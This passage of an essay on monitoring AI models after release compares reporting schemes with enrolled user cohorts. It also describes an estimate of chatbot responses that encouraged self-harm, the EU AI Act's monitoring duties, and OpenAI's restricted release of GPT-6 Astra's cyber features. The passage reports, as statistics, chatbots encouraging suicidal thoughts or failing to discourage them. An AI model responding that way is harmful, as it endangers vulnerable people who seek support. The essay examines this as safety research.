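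As with medicines, individual reports are better than cohorts for finding rare and striking reactions. If 1 in 100,000 of a new model's 100 million users has such a reaction, and only 1% of those affected report it, the administrator still receives ten reports. A cohort with 11,740 completed responses has only an 11% chance of including at least one affected user.

For the rise from 2 to 4 per 1,000, the cohort is more useful than the reports. At the same reporting rate, the administrator would receive 4,000 reports instead of 2,000, but a newspaper story that doubled people's willingness to report would also double the number of reports. The administrator could use the cohort to tell the two apart, because everyone in it is asked.

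A reporting scheme should come first because it costs little and could cover every model. An enrolled cohort is worth the expense for a few very widely used models, when there is reason to suspect a harm that develops slowly or looks like ordinary misfortune.

#### Estimating harm in a defined population

Another inexpensive method is to combine public figures. Mengesha and colleagues begin by specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. In their main example, they ask how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when Americans sought support.

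Such conversations rose from an estimated 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Harmful responses rose from an estimated 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share of conversations with a harmful response fell from 60% to about 33%. After duplicates and general articles were removed, the OECD's database of news reports yielded one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025, so a count of news stories would have suggested that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

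The estimate depends heavily on one company's data. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and Mengesha and colleagues applied this figure to every chatbot in both years. They also used OpenAI's scores for how well its models handled "challenging" conversations. If ordinary conversations are easier to handle, the estimate of 4 million harmful responses is too high. When they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, they found only a 59% probability that exposure was rising while harm per conversation was falling.

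A harmful response is also not an injury, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot discover new kinds of harm. The method would work well alongside a cohort. The cohort's operator could use the same four-part question to define each event and replace some of the method's assumptions with users' answers.

### What European law requires

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment, to monitor them after release, but the Act does not require anyone to enrol users. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, a voluntary code of practice contains a similar measure as a way of complying with the Act. Providers have to collect and analyse relevant data by internal and external methods. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither the Act nor the code specifies how to analyse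 the data.

The Act also requires companies that supply or use high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but for general-purpose models with systemic risk, only the supplier must report. A firm that uses a general-purpose agent may therefore have no duty to report harm to a customer if the use is not classed as high-risk. The reports go to different authorities, and the Act does not require anyone to combine or publish them.

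The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later. The high-risk duties will apply later than lawmakers first intended, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 depending on the type of system (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

A developer could use an enrolled cohort to help meet these duties, but it could also rely on its own logs and the complaints it receives. California has a narrower law, and New York has one that will apply from 2027. Both laws cover only a few leading developers and concern catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, so they probably wouldn't cover a rise in psychosis among users.

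### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra's cyber features

In September 2026 OpenAI said that it would limit the full cyber capabilities of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). This limit resembles Dollery's first quota of patients for a new drug, except that he also wanted to register the patients and send each one a questionnaire. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but does not by itself show what happened when the testers used it.

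OpenAI would have an unusually complete list of users to follow. It could record what each tester did with the model, ask at fixed times about events, and compare the results with those of testers who got access later. But specialists selected for their trustworthiness are a poor guide to how the public would use the same features. Cyberattacks also harm the owners of the attacked systems, who would not be on the list. OpenAI would have to ask them about break-ins too, and many would not know which model, if any, an attacker had used.
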